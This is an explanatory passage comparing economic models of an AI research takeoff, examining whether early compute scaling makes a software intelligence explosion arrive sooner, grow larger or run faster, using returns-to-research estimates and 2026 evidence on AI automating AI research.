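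The change from the first row to the second could be quick. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research that only people could do before. At the pace since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, AI would go from automating half the tasks to nine-tenths in about eight months. Over those months, a large stock of chips bought years earlier would go from adding little to research to multiplying it. Progress before the change would give little warning of it, so the effect of early scaling on takeoff would be hard to foresee.

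The model doesn't include training compute, so early scaling can't bring capability forward within it. But Tadepalli attributes only 46 percent of the growth in the time horizon to software and the rest to compute. Larger training runs should therefore let AI take over research tasks sooner.

### The models compared

The AI Futures Project's model appears only in the second of these tables because it differs from the others mainly in its list of research inputs.

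| Model | Is research compute an input to software progress? | How easily can AI labour make up for other inputs? | Does spending respond to AI progress? | What limits software? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, 2023 | Not separately from research spending | Task by task, as training runs grow | Yes, and strongly once AI is valuable | Ideas get harder to find |
| *GATE* | Not separately from research spending | With difficulty: elasticity of 0.61 between tasks | Yes, and a planner can foresee the need | Ideas get harder to find |
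| Software-hardware model | Only by running AI researchers | Fairly easily: elasticity of 1 | Only as the economy grows | Ideas get harder to find, but there is no ceiling |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes, for experiments and for running AI researchers | Left open for measurement | Only in the fuller version | Ideas get harder to find; training compute sets a ceiling in one variant |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Only by running AI researchers | With difficulty: elasticity of 0.61 between tasks | No, compute is fixed | Ideas get harder to find, but there is no ceiling |

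All of them allow early scaling to make at least part of takeoff faster, but for different reasons.

| Model | Arrival of takeoff | Speed afterwards | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, 2023 | Earlier | Higher peak; the whole crossing could be longer or shorter | Riché's runs for the peak, otherwise inferred |
| *GATE* | Earlier | Depends on how costly it is to add chips quickly | Inferred |
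| Software-hardware model | Not part of the model | Faster, because more AI researchers can run | Inferred |
| AI Futures Project | Earlier | Faster, if coding labour and judgement had been scarce | Inferred |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Earlier | Faster, if experiments would otherwise run short | Inferred |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Earlier, through training compute outside the model | Faster, mostly once AI can do nearly all research tasks | Inferred |

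Takeoff models that put no ceiling on software quality can't show whether early scaling enlarges the software overhang. In the threshold arithmetic, that overhang was *L*/*S*, the best possible software divided by the software in use. If software can improve without limit, *L* is infinite, and so is the overhang, with or without early scaling. The software-hardware model and *Efficiency vs Capability* have no such ceiling, so they can show how fast AI researchers would improve software, but not how much room for improvement they would have if they started from cruder software.

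## Would more compute make the jump after automation larger?

The size of the jump after AI research is automated is how much software improvement remains, and its speed is how quickly automated researchers can make that improvement. If software has a fixed limit, crossing the takeoff threshold with ten times the compute and a tenth of the software efficiency adds one order of magnitude to the size. The effect on speed depends on what automated researchers can do with the extra compute.

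### How far could software improve?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the size by comparing AI training with human learning:

1. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 30 years of learning, that comes to about 10²⁴ operations.
2. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, which makes it four orders of magnitude less efficient than a human learner. Because both figures are uncertain, they use a range of two to six.
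3. Human learning isn't at the limit either. People study for only part of the day, brains get little experience for their size, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden's list of possible gains adds up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but they lower the top of the range to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap.
4. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

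Early scaling affects the second step. If the first such AI took 10²⁹ operations to train because its algorithms were cruder, it would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a human learner, and the middle of the total range would move from 11 to 12 orders of magnitude. This is the same arithmetic as for the threshold, now with an estimate of the limit.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the extra order of magnitude is worth about a year of progress at that pace. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six orders of magnitude might bring a thousand times as many AI copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable.

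The estimate of the limit is very speculative. Epoch AI reports that the efficiency of training GPT-2 rose a hundredfold in three years, and Davidson and Houlden found no past gain much larger than that. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one author accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the paper's simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Early scaling adds an order of magnitude, which is small compared with that uncertainty.

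### Does software get harder to improve faster than AI gets better?

In Forethought's essay on automating AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure the returns to software research by *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. (Here *r* no longer stands for the price of compute.)

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as good supplies twice as much research labour. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in this case, but the five doublings still make software about 30 times better in ten months.

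Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for several kinds of software and added their own rough estimate for algorithms in general. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a newer estimate, for the efficiency of running AI models, and lists others.

| Kind of software | *r* | Range | Estimated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Epoch AI |
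| Running AI models | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | – | Eth and Davidson |

Most of these figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson think that new capabilities could as much as double *r*, and that gains from other sources, such as scaffolding, could double it again. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical progress happened while compute was growing, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth.

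Scale-dependent algorithms could lower *r* much further. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency progress, one of which covers only the changes that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. Those changes made training just 2.6 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If AI researchers could make only that kind of progress on a fixed stock of chips, *r* would be about 0.1. That is probably far too pessimistic, because the 2.6-fold gain excludes improvements in training data, and researchers could still discover scale-dependent methods that work on the chips they already have.

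Eth and Davidson also give a reason why early automation makes an explosion more likely. When software reaches its limit, *r* must be zero, because more research can't improve it. The sooner AI automates research, the less *r* will have fallen. The argument depends on the state of the software, so it applies to a project that crosses the threshold early because it has more chips.

The effect seems modest, though. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of software. Their central case starts with *r* at 1.2 and software 11 orders of magnitude from its limit. One order of magnitude further from the limit, *r* would be about 1.3, a small change compared with their range of 0.4 to 3.6.

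### How fast would the jump be?

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after 30 equally capable AI copies replace each researcher at a company, with every copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour grows 900-fold, but software progress speeds up much less because experiments still need chips and the copies duplicate each other's work. Several rough methods, including surveys of researchers and a simple economic model, suggested speed-ups of 10- to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements already.

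Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that AI researchers would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance of more than ten. For four months instead of a year, their estimates are 40 and 10 percent. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent rate, with compute and software both contributing. They assume that each has contributed half, so three years of progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement.

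In these simulations, compute stays constant after automation. A variant adds a five-year run-up in which compute grows about 4,000-fold and AI gradually takes over more of the research. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises from 17 to 32 percent. But the variant also starts further from the limit and with a higher *r*, and Davidson and Houlden think these settings probably explain the difference. The variant doesn't measure the effect of buying chips early.

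Their research equation gives a rough idea of that effect. In the central case, labour and compute have equal weight (0.5 each), σ is 1, and λ, which captures duplicated effort, is 0.6. Ten times as many chips for experiments make software progress about twice as fast, since 10^(0.5 × 0.6) is about 2. Ten times as many chips for running AI researchers double it again. Starting with software a tenth as efficient means each chip runs fewer AI researchers, but the remaining discoveries are easier, which partly makes up for this, so progress slows by only about 15 percent. A project that scaled early would therefore begin takeoff with software progress about 3.4 times as fast as it otherwise would be.

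### The conditions for an explosion

The 3.4-fold figure depends on σ being 1. Whitfill and Wu work out when software progress would accelerate without limit for other values. They use the research equation from before,

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ,

and assume that AI can do everything a human researcher can. Research labour is then

*L* = *H* + *A* · *M*/*c*,

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *M* is the compute available for running AI researchers, and *c* is the compute that one of them needs at the starting level of software. The weight of compute in *F* is γ.

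| Researchers and chips | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Complements (σ below 1) | φ > 1 |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress can then accelerate forever only if each discovery makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh everything else. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers could have caused an explosion without any growth in their numbers.

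If σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for missing experiments, and the condition is the same as *r* > 1, since *r* equals λ/(1 − φ) when labour is the only input that counts. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research effort takes part in the feedback, so *r* has to exceed 1/(1 − γ). That is 2 if compute and labour have equal weight, and about 3 if compute has the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill use. Most of the estimates in the table of returns are above 1 but below 2, so the value of σ could decide the question. (Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 already allows for fixed hardware, so it would be wrong to raise the bar for it as well.)

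As in the software-hardware model, buying more chips can make a fizzle larger but can't turn it into an explosion. If σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort is proportional to research compute. In Davidson's example, where σ is 0.83, ten times the research compute raises the ceiling from 32 to 320 times today's pace.

### Two worlds at the same threshold

We can work out how early scaling changes an explosion from Whitfill and Wu's equations, although they don't address the question themselves. In the earlier example, World A crossed the threshold with ten times the training compute of World B and a tenth of the software efficiency. It had four orders of magnitude of software improvement left, compared with three in World B. Suppose World A also has ten times as many chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, and that AI researchers far outnumber human researchers in both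 worlds.

Raw research compute may be what matters. Once World A's software is as good as World B's was at the threshold, World A has ten times as many experiments and AI researchers as World B at every later level of software. Multiplying both by ten multiplies research effort by ten for any σ, because *F* has constant returns to scale. If λ is 1, World A's software then improves ten times as fast as World B's.

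The other possibility is that research depends on near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu write their number as

*E* = *x* · *K*/*C*,

where *C* is training compute and *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is as informative as a full-size one, *x* is 1,000. World A has ten times the research compute and ten times the training compute, so *E* is the same in both worlds. Better algorithms don't raise it either, because they improve experiments and final training runs in the same proportion. World A still has ten times as many AI researchers at each level of software, but they add nothing if σ is 0, which is roughly what Whitfill and Wu estimated for this version.

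The table shows how long each world takes to reach the limit of software. The assumptions are that World B takes five years in every row, λ is 1, φ is 0, and compute and labour have equal weight where σ is 1.

| What research depends on | World B | World A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw research compute | 5 years | about 6 months |
| Near-frontier experiments, σ = 1 | 5 years | 1.6 years |
| Near-frontier experiments, σ = 0 | 5 years | 5 years |

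In the first row, the objection to early scaling fully holds because World A makes a larger jump in a tenth of the time. A lower λ weakens the effect. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.4, which keeps *r* at 1, World A takes about 16 months.

In the last row, World A makes a larger jump in the same time. The extra order of magnitude adds almost no time because, with φ at 0, the last few doublings take nearly all of it. If φ were 1, every order of magnitude would take equally long, and World A's jump would take 6.7 years. Scaling early would then make the jump larger but also make it take longer, which is closer to what supporters of early scaling want.

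That result depends on World A continuing to train at ten times World B's scale. Once its software has caught up, World A could shrink its training runs to World B's scale and run ten times as many near-frontier experiments as World B, because the frontier it has to match would be smaller. Its models would then be no better than World B's, but it could use them to improve software quickly and then return to full-size runs. So the advantage of extra chips disappears only if researchers must test new methods close to the size of the largest model their chips could train.

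### Are better AI researchers cheaper to run?

If *A* · *M*/*c* is the right formula, both worlds can run the same number of AI researchers on the first day of takeoff, because World A's tenfold advantage in chips exactly offsets its less efficient software. But most estimates of algorithmic progress measure the compute needed to train a model, and a method that reduces training compute doesn't always reduce the compute needed to run the model.

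Davidson and Houlden consider the case where efficiency gains come from making models smaller. A model a third of the size needs about a third of the compute to run but only a ninth to train, because it also needs less training data. A tenfold gain in training efficiency then cuts the compute needed to run each copy by a factor of only about 3.2, so World A starts with 3.2 times as many AI researchers as World B.

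The next table compares the two worlds on the first day, with σ at 1 and equal weights. World B is 1 throughout.

| Fall in running costs when training becomes ten times more efficient | World A's AI researchers | Its research effort, if raw compute matters | Its research effort, if near-frontier experiments matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold | 1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 3.2-fold | 3.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
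| None | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |

If near-frontier experiments matter and σ is 0, the last column is 1 in every row. These figures understate the percentage growth in World A's software, because World A's next discoveries are ones that human researchers in World B have already made.

The amount of compute needed to run each AI researcher matters less later, since World A can run ten times as many researchers once its software matches World B's. But it also determines whether any feedback exists. If better software neither reduced that amount nor made AI researchers more capable, research labour would stay fixed, and an explosion would require φ > 1 whatever the value of σ.

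### Has the feedback begun?

AI companies already use AI to speed up their research, but Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for progress to keep accelerating on its own. That would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to increase research effort by 15 percent, and they roughly estimated the increase at 9 percent.

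Both figures could easily be wrong. The 15 percent assumes that *r* is about 1. With Anson Ho's guess of tenfold growth in software efficiency, *r* is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 percent, so the estimated 9 percent would be enough.

But 9 percent is probably too high. It is based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. It also assumes that research effort depends only on researchers' productivity. If labour accounts for only a third of that effort and compute for the rest, the figure falls to about 3 percent.

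The figure is also an average over all the progress since February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent. If AI had no effect on productivity during the first half of that progress, a fourfold gain during the second half would be about 19 percent per point, enough to pass even the stricter test.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests the feedback is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers in 64 percent of cases in a comparison of research decisions, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, though they still fail most complex debugging problems. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but the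 result on decisions matters more because extra chips alone can't supply good judgement.

An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can easily check its own results, as when it makes existing code run faster. If a program already gets half the possible performance out of a chip, AI can at most double its speed. The gains would then come in a spurt and slow down until AI could also improve the harder parts of AI development. Extra chips would make such a spurt more valuable, since the improvement would apply to all of them, but they wouldn't raise the limit on how much faster the code could run on each chip.

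Forecasters disagree about how soon a lasting acceleration might come. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate forecasts) gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with those in the study, because an AI could build its successor without each generation arriving faster than the last.

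Better data on efficiency would narrow the disagreement most, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In its simulations, none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest progress did. Tadepalli also notes that developers publish different statistics on how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic, for example, sorted its model research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only the overall shares.
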